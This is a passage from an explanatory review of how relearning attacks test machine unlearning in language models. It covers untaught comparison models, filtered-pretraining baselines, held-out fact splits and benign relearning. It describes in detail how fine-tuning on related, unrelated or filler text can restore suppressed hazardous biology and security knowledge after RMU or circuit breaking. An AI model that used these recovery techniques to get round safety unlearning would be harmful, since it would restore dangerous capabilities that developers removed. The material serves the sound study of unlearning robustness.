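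These figures come from the small models. Lee and colleagues also applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a public Google model with about two billion parameters, to remove the hazardous knowledge covered by the WMDP benchmark. Relearning became slower, but scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by an average of 4.88 per cent, and other methods had a similar trade-off. They had repaired the model with 300 million tokens, or 0.015 per cent of the amount used to pretrain it. When they raised α to .6, the value used for the small models, MMLU accuracy stayed at 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. They also had no Gemma trained without the hazardous material, so although the experiment can rank the methods, it can't show how close any of them came to removing the knowledge.

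### When the suppressed model is the slower one

An untaught model can also relearn faster than a suppressed one. In the *UNO* test of image generators, this happened with handwritten digits but not with faces. Generators trained on the MNIST dataset had to relearn the digit 1, and larger ones trained on CelebA, a set of photographs, had to relearn male faces. On MNIST, the share of 1s rose 0 to 0.32 times as much in the suppressed generators as in the one retrained without the digit. On CelebA, the share of male faces rose 1.33 to 1.53 times as much in the suppressed generators as in the one retrained without male faces.

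The CelebA figures suggest that something useful for drawing male faces had survived. On MNIST, a generator with no trace of the digit should relearn it about as fast as one that never learned it, which would give a ratio near 1. A ratio of .3 means that the unlearning made the digit unusually hard for the model to learn. *UNO* treats this as a sign that the digit was successfully forgotten, but some knowledge of it could survive despite that difficulty.

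The zero came from gradient ascent, which had wrecked the generator. Its score on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, rose from 21 to 612, and its images looked nothing like the original model's. A model that can no longer draw digits will be slow to relearn a 1, so the tester needs to check performance on the retain set before comparing relearning speeds, and leave out models that no longer work.

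Training is random, so even a perfect twin is only one of the models it could have produced. *Erased, but Not Gone* therefore defines the ideal reference as the whole distribution of models that retraining could produce. In practice, this means using different seeds to train several models that were never taught the behaviour. If they need between 30 and 50 steps to learn it, a suppressed model that needs 35 is within the normal range, although a comparison with the slowest twin alone would have shown it needing 30 per cent fewer steps.

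*UNO* gives no such ratio for its largest generator, an image model with 675 million parameters, because retraining it from scratch would have taken too much compute. Most people who test large language models have the same problem and need a substitute for the retrained model.

### Models trained on filtered data

Some developers have already paid for the expensive pretraining run. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models with the same architecture and 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained the original model on unfiltered data. They trained others on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats, which made these models close to untaught. They made a suppressed model by applying circuit breaking to the original model. This training method redirects the activations for harmful text so that they no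 longer resemble those of the original model.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned these models on two passes through 24,453 documents about the removed subject, a total of 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. Two runs updated all the weights, and two used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They report that the filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best existing methods applied after pretraining. They also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the removed subject did not change. The Wikipedia text could hardly have taught the missing biology, so the model suppressed by circuit breaking must have kept it.

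The researchers released the models, so other people can apply their own unlearning method to the unfiltered one and use a filtered one as the untaught model. The match isn't exact, because filtering also changed the rest of the training data. The stronger filter dropped every document with two or more terms from a keyword list, which removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of those in a final stage of selected, higher-quality text. The weaker filter passed the flagged documents in the final stage to a classifier, which cleared nearly half of them. This suggests that the strongly filtered model also missed a good deal of harmless biology, which may be one reason it was slow to learn the hazardous part. With the weaker filter, the researchers filled the gaps in the final stage with documents the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of scientific text similar.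 The filtered models also saw some of their remaining text more than once, so that all models trained on the same number of tokens.

The pair doesn't help test an unrelated model such as Llama, which differs in architecture, training text and amount of training. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that, even within the pair, rescaling some of a model's weights without changing its outputs can erase or reverse the difference in relearning speed.

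How much the filter misses also affects the result. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on web text and filtered out the medical content in one of three ways: dropping whole documents, leaving medical words in the text but not training the model to predict them, or replacing those words with a placeholder. They also applied RMU to a model trained on unfiltered text. They then trained all these models on medical papers until each predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. For each model, they used the learning rate that reached this point in the fewest steps.

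| Comparison model | Tokens it needed, relative to the RMU model | Saving by the RMU model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole documents removed | 1.5 times as many | 33 per cent |
| Medical words not used as training targets | 3 times as many | 67 per cent |
| Medical words replaced | 13 times as many | 92 per cent |

The suppressed model appears to have saved a third of the training or more than nine tenths of it, depending on which model it is compared with. Document filtering left a lot of medical text in the training data, and the document-filtered model did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. The model trained with placeholders did only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth. Because the document-filtered model had already learned some of the medical material, comparing against it makes the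 saving look too small. Comparing against the placeholder model could make the saving look too large, because that model had rarely seen medical words even as context and may have needed extra training just to get used to them. In this case the suppressed model was faster than all three comparison models even though it started out much worse at predicting medical text, so starting performance was a poor guide to how much training a model would need.

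A model trained on filtered data works best as a comparison when the behaviour depends on specific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suspect that toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests don't require precise information, so a model can develop them from general abilities. If so, a model that has never seen toxic text may still learn to produce it quickly, and equally fast relearning in a suppressed model would be little evidence that a pathway for the behaviour survived suppression.

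### Invented facts and fresh items

An exact twin, trained without the facts to be forgotten, is easiest to make when the tester has invented those facts, as with the fictional authors in TOFU. *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used TOFU models trained only on the retain set as the target for unlearning in versions of Llama with one and three billion parameters. Its memorisation score is higher when the model has memorised less. When the task was to forget 5 per cent of the fictional authors, the smaller original model scored .08, the retrained one .64 and a standard version of RMU .81. If the aim is to resemble a model that never learned the facts, RMU overshot the target, so its higher score was not a better result.

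The weakness of invented facts is that the model learns them in a short fine-tuning run after pretraining. A well-known real fact appears many times in the pretraining data, in different wording and alongside related facts, so the model may store it differently. A method that completely removes fictional authors could therefore still leave traces of a real person. Applying the result to pretrained knowledge requires assuming that such knowledge behaves like recently added facts.

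The tester can also compare items within the suppressed model, by training it on facts it learned before suppression and on facts it never learned, and measuring how fast it learns each group. Groninger and Groninger did something similar with their shuffled pairs, as did Hetherington and Seidenberg with the sums involving 3. Training on both groups starts from the same weights, so differences in architecture, pretraining or general learning speed cannot explain the result.

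The forgotten and fresh facts may still differ in difficulty, because facts learned in pretraining tend to concern better-known people and places, while fresh ones may involve unfamiliar names or less predictable answers. Testers who invent the facts can avoid this by randomly choosing half for the original training and keeping the other half as fresh items. They can't do this with knowledge the model already had when they received it. The subject of the fresh facts also matters, because RMU disturbs a model's activations for a whole topic. If that topic is viruses, a fresh fact about viruses may be hard to learn for the same reason as a forgotten one, while a fresh fact about geography may not be.

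If an untaught model is available, the tester can give it both groups of items as well. Suppose that the models need the following numbers of steps (the figures are invented):

| | Facts the suppressed model once knew | Fresh facts |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed model | 12 | 30 |
| Untaught model | 40 | 50 |

On the old facts alone, the suppressed model saves 1 − 12/40, or 70 per cent, compared with the untaught one. But it also learns the fresh facts faster, in 30 steps against 50, although neither model has seen them before, so part of the saving comes from a general advantage. Within the suppressed model, the old facts take 60 per cent fewer steps than the fresh ones. Some of that is because they are easier, since the untaught model also learns them in 20 per cent fewer steps. Dividing one ratio by the other allows for both differences:

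1 − (12/30) / (40/50) = 50 per cent

The calculation assumes that a model's general speed and a fact's difficulty each multiply the number of steps by a constant factor. If so, the suppressed model relearned the old facts in half the steps expected from its speed and their difficulty, and a residual pathway is a plausible reason. Without the untaught model, the tester would have only the top row and would report a saving of 60 per cent, without knowing how much of it came from the old facts being easier.

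## Did the training data bring the behaviour back, or teach it?

The data for a relearning test usually contain the behaviour itself, so they can teach it even to a model that never had it. If a tester fine-tunes a suppressed model on "She was born in Lisbon" and then asks where she was born, the answer "Lisbon" may come from the old training or from the new sentence. Fine-tuning a model that never learned the fact would show how much the sentence teaches on its own, but such a model is rarely available for pretrained knowledge. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that the relearning data in Lynch and colleagues' Harry Potter experiment directly answer some of the test prompts, such as one that begins "Harry Potter's friends are".

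Deeb and Roger avoid the problem by testing the model on held-out items, which are suppressed facts left out of the relearning data. Suppose a developer has unlearned the birth cities of 100 unconnected people. A tester fine-tunes the model on 80 of the cities and asks about the other 20. If the 80 answers don't help predict the other 20, and the model now gets most of the 20 right, the information must have been in its weights before the fine-tuning.

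### Splitting the facts

The tester takes a set of facts that nobody could realistically work out from one another or from the rest of the training data, and splits them at random into two groups, T and V. The developer makes the model unlearn both groups. An attacker then receives the model's weights and the facts in T, and tries to recover V. Deeb and Roger's attack is ordinary fine-tuning on T. It can work because the unlearning treated both groups alike. If the model learned to avoid a whole type of question, fine-tuning it to answer questions about T may undo the avoidance for V as well.

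Training on T can't teach the model V, so the attacker can train for as long as it helps. In an ordinary relearning test, the tester has to keep the training short, or the model may simply learn the material again.

The score on V is also a way to estimate something that nobody can measure directly. By Deeb and Roger's definition, a fact is gone only when the mutual information between the final weights and the answer is zero. If a retrained model answers the questions in V far better than chance, its weights must contain information about the answers. If it answers at chance level, they probably don't, but a different attack might still succeed. Deeb and Roger therefore define the best unlearning method as the one that leaves the lowest score against the strongest attack:

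best method = the unlearning procedure that minimises [the maximum, over all attacks using T, of expected accuracy on V]

Deeb and Roger ran most of their experiments on Llama 3 8B. They prepared three sets of facts that the model had learned in pretraining. The first pairs twentieth-century events with their years. The second contains the WMDP questions, except those that test skills or rely on the same piece of information as another question. The third contains exam questions from MMLU, which they grouped into ten subject areas with little in common. They used four of these areas as T, one as V and five as the retain set. For all three sets, T had 628 questions and V had 157.

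They applied gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on incorrect answers. For the main results they chose settings that lowered accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5 per cent. The unlearning used plain statements of the facts, while the retraining and the tests used multiple-choice questions. They retrained each model for six passes through T at each of six learning rates, and report the accuracy at the best rate, averaged over two choices of V. Their measure is the recovery rate:

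recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T / accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T

The original model gets the same retraining because practice with the question format could improve its score too.

### How much came back

For the pretrained facts, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every unlearning method. Deeb and Roger also checked whether the methods had failed only because they had to preserve the model's other abilities. They applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 per cent, and retraining on T still brought back most of the held-out years.

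The results were different for facts that the model had learned in an extra round of fine-tuning, which paired invented names with random years of birth. The recovery rate was still high after RMU, but below 35 per cent after gradient difference and after training on incorrect answers. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. If so, benchmarks built on invented facts, such as TOFU, make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for pretrained knowledge. However, Deeb and Roger tested only one set of invented facts.

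Guessing among four options gives 25 per cent, so a recovery rate of 35 per cent does not mean that a third of the facts survived. Deeb and Roger also took a Llama 3 that had never seen the invented birthdays and retrained it on T. Its best score on V was 31.2 per cent. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a model that had lost all of them would still have a recovery rate of about 31 per cent. The two methods with rates below 35 per cent may have left almost nothing that this attack could find.

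The same correction matters for newer methods. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on computer security questions from WMDP, with 80 per cent of the facts in T and 20 per cent in V. The original model scored 57.6 per cent. RMU lowered the score to 28.7 per cent, and retraining on T raised it to 54.6. With the most resistant method, which combines three recent techniques, the score started at 25.9 and rose only to 31.6, while the model still did almost as well as the original on MMLU. Dividing 31.6 by 57.6 gives 55 per cent, which would suggest that more than half the knowledge had returned. Subtracting 25 points for guessing from both scores reduces the share to 20 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for RMU. The poor results of 2024 therefore describe the methods of that time, and some later methods leave much less for retraining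 to recover.

A low score is only informative if the attack can recover facts that are present. To check this, Deeb and Roger built a model known to still hold the facts. They froze the second half of its layers and trained the first half on the invented birthdays until the model got 98 per cent of them right. Then they froze the first half, so the layers that had learned the birthdays could not change, and applied gradient difference to the second half. They used the birthdays of other invented people as the retain set, so the model had to stop giving some birthdays while still giving others. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the forget set to 35 per cent and left it at 82 per cent on the retain set. Retraining on T quickly raised accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 83 per cent, about the same as on the retain set.

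The attack therefore found facts that were known to be present, and an untaught model stayed near chance, which supports using the attack to test for invented birthdays. These checks also make its earlier failure after gradient difference more interesting. Gradient difference left birthdays recoverable when it could change only the upper layers, but it may really have removed them when it could change all the layers. The two experiments had different retain sets and settings, so the frozen layers may not be the whole explanation.

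### When the split leaks

Deeb and Roger had no model that had never learned the pretrained facts. The 88 per cent figure depends on their judgement that the questions in T and V are unrelated, which is harder to guarantee than it looks.

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of the 200 fictional authors in TOFU, then fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU existed, so it could not have known anything about these authors. Training on some questions should not have helped it answer questions about other authors, but its accuracy on those improved significantly. Feng and colleagues conclude that the questions contain accidental patterns that give away some of the answers.

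One such pattern could be the length of the options. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found that the correct answer was the longest option in 52 per cent of the WMDP security questions on which a relearning attack had improved accuracy, compared with 14 per cent of the rest. They suspect that people can guess the answers to some questions without knowing the subject. A model could learn from T to choose the longest option, and do the same on V.

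The problem remains even after dividing by the original model's score. Suppose the original scores 60 per cent after retraining, and a shortcut lets a model with no knowledge of the subject score 45 per cent. That model's recovery rate would be 75 per cent. The shortcuts in Deeb and Roger's questions may be much weaker than this, and their set of historical years leaves little room for differences in length. But we can only measure the shortcuts' strength by testing an untaught model, so the split reduces the need for one but doesn't remove it.

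Multiple-choice tests can also exaggerate what a model has regained. Feng and colleagues scored the same questions by the answer letter to which the model gave the highest probability, and then by the answer text to which it gave the highest probability. After relearning, the models nearly matched the original on letters but not on text, particularly if they had been unlearned with NPO. Hu and colleagues report something similar for RMU. They could easily restore multiple-choice performance but could not get the model to complete sentences correctly. Deeb and Roger retrained and tested their models on multiple-choice questions, so the 88 per cent measures how often the models recognised the right answer, and producing it without a list of options may be harder.

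Sometimes the facts are connected by nature, and no careful selection will separate them. A knowledge graph records facts as links between entities, such as a person and an employer, and a model trained on it gives each entity a list of numbers from which it scores possible links. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, deleted facts from models of this type and then continued training on other true facts. A model retrained from scratch without the deleted facts got some of them back too, because the remaining facts implied them. They therefore count only the difference:

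leakage = (unlearned model's gain on the forgotten facts) − (retrained model's gain on the same facts)

This is the excess gain from the invented learning curves, except that none of the forgotten facts are in the training data. In one experiment, a recent unlearning method pushed the deleted facts almost as far down the model's rankings as retraining did. During continued training, the facts regained about as much as the method had taken away, beyond what the retrained model inferred. The old and new facts shared entities, and training on the new facts moved those entities' numbers back.

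### Related text and public information

Hu and colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker could recover unlearned material without having any of it. They call this benign relearning and describe it as jogging the model's memory.

They first tested attackers who have part of the forget set. They took ten fictional authors from TOFU whom Phi-1.5 had unlearned by gradient ascent. They chose one book by each author, left out every question that mentioned it, and retrained the model on questions from the rest. One author had written *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. Before unlearning, the model could complete a list of his books with the second title, but afterwards it wrote "Tensor Law" instead. After retraining on questions that mentioned only the first book, it gave the second title again. In a similar test with Harry Potter, retraining on sentences without the words "Hermione"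 or "Granger" brought back the name "Hermione Granger".

More than 70 per cent of attempts succeeded after light unlearning, but fewer did after longer unlearning. In the TOFU test, the success rate fell after about 40 steps of retraining, whichever unlearned model Hu and colleagues started from, so a single measurement at the end of a long run could have missed much of the recovery.

They then used only public information. For the hazardous biology and security knowledge in WMDP, they picked 15 questions, found related public articles, and had a GPT model write general paragraphs on the same subjects that didn't answer any of the test questions. GPT-4 scored the models' free-text answers to 70 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. In one set of experiments, which used LoRA for unlearning, the original model averaged 5.92. Unlearning with gradient ascent reduced the average to 1.67, and retraining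 on the paragraphs raised it to 5.2. When the original model was unlearned with NPO instead, its average fell to 1, and retraining raised it to 5.08.

These scores are weaker evidence than they appear. They mostly reflect how relevant an answer is, and the unlearned model's sample answer is a string of broken words. If the model relearned only how to write sensible paragraphs about biology, without the hazardous details, its score would still rise considerably. Hu and colleagues also had no untaught model to retrain on the same paragraphs.

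Their test with copied text is more convincing, because nobody could guess the text. They trained Llama 2 to memorise an excerpt from one of the novels, unlearned it, and retrained the model on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione that contained no text from the excerpt. Given the first half of an 80-word passage, the retrained model produced a continuation much closer to the original wording than the unlearned model did, especially when the unlearning method was gradient ascent or NPO. In some cases the retrained model reproduced the text word for word.

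To study the process in a simpler setting, Hu and colleagues had a model memorise sequences of common first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark". They made the model unlearn the sequences until it never produced the pair. They then retrained it on text that always stopped at "Anthony", so "Mark" was never a training target. Finally, they gave the model 100 new sequences that ended in "Anthony" and counted how often it produced the pair.

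| Retraining steps | Pair occurred once in the original training | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The column for a single occurrence works as a control. If the retraining text itself had taught the model to continue with "Mark", the pair would have appeared in that column too. The pair's return depended on how strongly the original training had connected the two names, and the unlearning had apparently left much of that connection in place.

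Retraining on English text ending in "Anthony" brought the pair back every time, while a set of female names did so 20 per cent of the time and gibberish 9 per cent. Hu and colleagues conclude that retraining is more effective when the text is related to the forgotten material. But Japanese text ending in "Anthony" also brought the pair back only 9 per cent of the time, which suggests that sharing the key word is not enough.

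### Shared topic or shared wording?

In 2025 some of the same researchers published BLUR, a benchmark that sorts retraining texts by how close their subject is to the forgotten material. Closer texts restored more of that material. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, noticed that the texts also differed in length. BLUR measured recovery after one pass through each text, so longer texts gave the model more gradient steps. When Yoon and colleagues allowed the same number of steps for each text and took the best score along the way, the closer texts lost most of their advantage. When the forgotten material was Harry Potter, the filler text "Lorem ipsum" restored about as much as passages about Harry.

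Yoon and colleagues thought that sentence structure might matter more than subject, and used TOFU to separate the two. They unlearned ten authors from a Llama 2 chat model, then tried to recover the authors' full names. The test questions gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. One retraining set had other questions about the same authors, such as their prizes or birthplaces. The other set asked for the full names of different authors, in almost the same words as the test questions.

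They measured the similarity of two sentences as 1 minus the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer sentence. Average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the name questions and 0.23 for the questions about the same authors. With all three unlearning methods, training on the name questions restored more of the missing names than training on the questions about the same authors. After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the questions about the same authors restored none, even though many of them contained the missing names. Training on the name questions about other people restored names within a few updates.

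Yoon and colleagues included a control that most of the other experiments lack. They gave both retraining sets to a model trained without the ten authors and checked it five times over 47 steps. It never produced any of the names. Neither set can teach the names, so the ones that the unlearned models produced had survived in those models' weights.

To explain the difference, Yoon and colleagues separated each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name itself. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of every word in the answer, but the template appears in many of the forgotten answers, so it gets pushed down again and again. Their measurements show the loss on the template rising faster than the loss on the name. The probability of a complete answer is a product:

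P(answer) = P(template) × P(name, given the template)

Suppose the answer's template starts with a probability of .9, and the correct name has a probability of .9 once the template is in place. Unlearning reduces the first to .001 and the second to .5. The probability of the complete answer drops from .81 to .0005, so the name appears to be gone. Retraining on other authors' names restores the template's probability to .9, which raises the probability of the complete answer to .45 without any training on the missing name.

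If this explanation is right, unlearning on varied wording should work better, because less of the change would be concentrated on any single template. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the forget set and repeated the experiment. This time, the loss on the template and the loss on the name rose together. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrases, retraining on the name questions about other authors no longer brought back any names.

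However, the two retraining sets differ in more than wording. The name questions are about authors the model was supposed to remember, while the other set is about authors it was supposed to forget. The name questions also ask for the same kind of information as the test, so part of their effect could come from practice in giving names, regardless of how the sentence is worded. The paraphrasing experiment supports the template explanation, but it changed the unlearning data, not the retraining data.

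"Jogging" a memory suggests that one piece of information reminds the model of another. That fits the result with "Anthony" and "Mark", but not the return of an author's name after training on questions about strangers, because nothing in that data could serve as a reminder. In that case the training seems to restore a general way of answering, and the name comes out because unlearning had hardly affected the model's knowledge of it. Both explanations imply that the information survived, but they differ in which data should reveal it. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a mathematical model that could cover either explanation, though only for knowledge added by fine-tuning. In it, training on a text restores knowledge the text does not contain if the training happens to favour answers that express that knowledge over answers that don't.

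The wording of the relearning data therefore matters as much to a tester as its subject. A tester who tried only the related questions after 50 steps of gradient ascent would have concluded that the names were gone. Feng and colleagues likewise found that relearning tended to need fewer examples when the examples were in the same format as the unlearning data. Yoon and colleagues point out that a company that lets customers fine-tune its models would need to do more than block data about the forgotten subject, because harmless questions about other people can have the same effect.

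### From one hazardous subject to another

Recovery can also spread between subjects that have little in common. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, used a variant of RMU to remove knowledge of hazardous biology and computer security from the chat model Zephyr-7B in a single run. The variant adds a fixed random vector to the model's activations for forget-set text. They then fine-tuned the model on five documents from one of the two forget sets and tested it on both subjects.

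| Model | Biology | Computer security |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9% | 43.3% |
| Unlearned | 26.8% | 25.3% |
| Unlearned, then trained on 5 biology documents | 59.0% | 33.6% |
| Unlearned, then trained on 5 security documents | 58.1% | 42.3% |

Training on five documents about computer security restored almost as much of the model's performance on biology as training on five documents about biology. The security documents can't have taught the model the answers to more than a thousand biology questions. More probably, the unlearning had blocked both subjects in a similar way, and the training removed the block. The effect was weaker in the other direction, with the biology documents restoring 8.3 of the 18 percentage points the model had lost in security.

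Ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, so the model needed text closer to the forgotten material. But filler text restored knowledge of Harry Potter, and the suppressed biology model of O'Brien and colleagues lost its protection after training on unrelated Wikipedia articles. How far recovery spreads evidently depends on the unlearning method. When Dang and colleagues replaced the random vector with one associated with truthfulness, positive sentiment or refusal, the five security documents raised the biology score by less than five points. Other attacks that changed the weights brought much of the knowledge back, so it was still there. Some image classifiers, by contrast, recover a deleted class without seeing any examples of it.

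The spread of recovery from one subject to another helps a tester who cannot safely train on the hazardous material itself, but it also makes the choice of T and V less obvious. Deeb and Roger's MMLU split already relied on this spread to some extent, since it put whole subject areas in T and a different one in V. Splitting by subject is less likely to leak information from T to V than splitting within a subject, but a block that covers only one subject may stay in place when the model trains on another.

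### Skills, and facts hidden one by one

Splitting the data works for facts because they can be independent of each other, but skills don't divide this way. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example of an ability for which suitable sets T and V are hard to build. A model that learns to write a loop for one program can write loops in the next, so training on some tasks will improve performance on others whether or not the model ever knew how to program.

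*Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) describes a recovery test that fine-tunes a model on the correct answers to 57 addition problems and then tests it on 24 others. If only the 57 improve, the model has memorised those answers. If the other 24 improve too, the manual's conclusion is that the model has relearned arithmetic. But a model that had never learned arithmetic might also work out the rule from 57 examples, so the held-out problems distinguish a skill from memorised answers without showing where the skill came from. Finding that out requires a comparison with a model that was never taught the skill, like the ones that Lee and colleagues trained without multiplication or Korean.

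The method can also miss facts that are still hidden in the model. Retraining on T restores V only if the two were hidden in a similar way. Deeb and Roger give the example of a model with each fact hidden in a different part of the network, perhaps in different layers. Retraining on T would then restore only the facts in T, and the score on V would be the same as if the facts in V had been removed. They intended their model with the frozen layers to approximate this case, but a single unlearning run had hidden all its birthdays in the same half of the network. They also recovered the facts from a model trained to resist fine-tuning, but had to search longer for suitable settings.

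In the paraphrasing experiment, a model that had unlearned the authors' names from varied wording did not recover them when it was trained on name questions about other people. The names may be gone, or the varied wording may have hidden each one separately enough that questions about other people no longer bring it back. To find out, a tester could train the model on the missing names and see whether it learns them faster than a model that never knew them. But the training data would then contain the answers, and the result would depend on how well the two models are matched.

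## What else could make one model learn faster than another?

A suppressed model can learn a fact faster than a model that was never taught it, even if both train on the same data and the suppressed model retains no trace of the fact. The suppressed model may already know the names involved or start from a higher score. Fine-tuning may also repair general damage caused by unlearning, or the model may learn faster in general. Each of these makes faster learning more likely even without a residual pathway, so speed is weaker evidence that one exists.

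Zhou's experiment was designed to distinguish between several of these explanations. It involves forgetting rather than unlearning. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, learned invented facts and then partly forgot them while learning other facts.

### Three histories for one fact

Zhou made up 576 facts, such as that the element of Myrorak is zoridium. The facts cover six kinds of property, with eight possible answers for each property and twelve names for each answer. Before any training, Zhou discarded the 12.6 per cent of candidate facts for which the model already ranked the chosen answer first.

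The model met each fact through one of three histories:

| History | What the model learned about Myrorak | Where it met the answer "zoridium" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct fact | Its element is zoridium, and its registry code is R-alpha | With Myrorak |
| Matched exposure | Its registry code is R-alpha | With another name, Dalooq |
| Wrong answer | Its element is queltrium, and its registry code is R-alpha | Not with Myrorak |

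In the matched-exposure history, the model saw the name and the answer as often as in the correct-fact history, in the same sentence patterns and over the same number of training steps, but never together. This history serves the same purpose as the shuffled pairs in Groninger and Groninger's memory experiment. The wrong-answer history controls for the possibility that the model gets better at answering questions about Myrorak's element whatever answer it has learned.

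Each fact went through every history in separate runs, so Zhou could compare the same fact across histories. If zoridium is an easy word to learn, it is easy in all three. Zhou saved the runs for a given seed only when they all passed a set of checks at the same moment. For example, each model had to answer at least 90 per cent of its learned facts correctly and give the correct registry code for at least 90 per cent of the matched-exposure facts. Without this rule, a model with one history might have learned faster only because it was better trained.

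The model then learned roughly 3,000 new facts with no reminders of the old ones. Zhou saved copies along the way, retrained each copy on two sentences stating the correct fact, and tested it with questions in different words.

### The saving in log-odds

Zhou's measure looks only at the eight possible answers. It divides the probability of the right one by the total for all eight, which gives p, and then takes the log-odds:

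L = ln [p / (1 − p)]

Restricting the measure to eight answers removes one source of false savings. Suppose the model gives zoridium a probability of .01 and the other seven elements a combined .07, with the rest going to words that are not elements. A little training on the format might raise these figures to .1 and .7. The right answer is now ten times as likely, but p is still .125 and L is unchanged, because the model has learned only that it should name an element.

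The gain after u updates is L after u updates minus L at the start. Zhou averages the gain over updates 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and subtracts one history's average from the other's:

saving = average gain with the correct fact − average gain with matched exposure

The main test used the copies saved after 100 steps of learning new facts. The saving was .160, .209 and .162 nats with the three seeds, averaging .177, and all three 95 per cent confidence intervals excluded zero. A nat is the unit of a natural logarithm, so .177 nats means the odds of the right answer rose by about 19 per cent more, averaged over the five measurements. At even odds, that would raise the probability from .50 to .54.

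The effect is small but hard to explain by familiarity with the words. In a second experiment with all three histories, the wrong-answer history had no advantage over matched exposure, with an average difference of −.002 nats. If practice with the question had produced the saving, the wrong-answer history should have shown it too. The correct-fact history again had an advantage over matched exposure, averaging .170 nats, although the interval for one seed included zero.

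In the wrong-answer control, a model that has learned "queltrium" may have to unlearn it, which could cancel a real benefit from knowing the question. The wrong-answer facts took slightly longer to relearn than the matched-exposure facts with every seed, which suggests such interference. Zhou therefore treats the .171-nat difference between the correct and wrong histories as an upper limit. A better control would expose the model to the question without teaching it any consistent answer.

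The saving was about 18 per cent of the updates needed to learn fresh facts, which the model had never seen in any form. This figure is rougher than the one in nats because the 192 fresh facts are a separate group and cannot be paired with the others.

### Unequal starting points

Equal gains from different starting scores don't mean the same thing, so subtracting the starting score doesn't make a comparison fair. In the tests that Xiao and colleagues ran on computer security questions, one unlearning method left the model at 20.2 per cent, and relearning on related questions raised it to 37.2, a gain of 17.0 points. With another method, the score rose from 31.7 to 43.3, a smaller gain of 11.6 points but a higher final score. Nearly five of the 17.0 points only brought the score up to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and the model could gain those without any knowledge, just by no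 longer avoiding the right answers. Xiao and colleagues say such gains are hard to interpret when the starting accuracies differ, and they also compare models that had forgotten equally.

A relearning test can also understate the saving when the model still remembers the facts. When Zhou tested the model immediately after it had learned the facts, the "saving" was −4.89 nats, because the model already knew the correct answers and had much less room to improve than it did on the matched-exposure facts. The saving was still −2.72 after 25 steps of learning new facts, then stayed between .18 and .21 from 50 to 250 steps. Testing only the earliest copies would have wrongly suggested that learning a fact makes it harder to learn again.

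Counting steps to a threshold has the opposite bias. A model that starts closer to the threshold will usually reach it sooner, even if it learns no faster.

At the main test point the model still favoured the right answer more for the facts it had learned. The head start was about .4 nats, more than twice the saving. If facts that start higher also rise faster, the head start alone could have produced the saving. Zhou checked this by fitting a line across the facts:

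saving for a fact = a + b × its remaining head start

Here a is the expected saving when there is no head start. Zhou used different question wordings to measure the head start and the saving, because otherwise a chance error in the starting score would affect both and make them correlate. The estimate of a was positive for all three seeds and larger than the unadjusted saving for two of them. A more flexible method, which fits a smooth curve to each history and compares the curves at equal starting levels, gave estimates of .222, .264 and .248 nats. The saving therefore doesn't seem to come from the head start. But both methods need enough facts for which the two histories start at the same level, and they correct only for the differences in behaviour that Zhou measured.

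### An equivalence test that could not succeed

Zhou had planned a cleaner comparison of the histories, at a point where the model behaved the same way on both. The plan set limits on the gap in log-odds and on the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are identical. The limit for the Jensen–Shannon distance was .03, but the distance never fell below about .042 in any healthy run.

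Zhou first thought the training had failed, but the limit of .03 on the distance between models was too strict. Two models with the same history but different random seeds were at least .040 apart on average (confidence interval .039 to .041), so the limit would have rejected even models that differed only by chance.

This mistake is easy to repeat because a small limit like .03 looks strict. To show that a suppressed model behaves like an untaught one, a study should first measure how much several untaught models differ from each other. The limit should be at least that large, but this measurement doesn't show how large a difference would matter in practice. Also, .042 isn't close enough to .040 to count as a pass after the fact, because the log-odds still differed and the two measures reached their lowest points at different steps.

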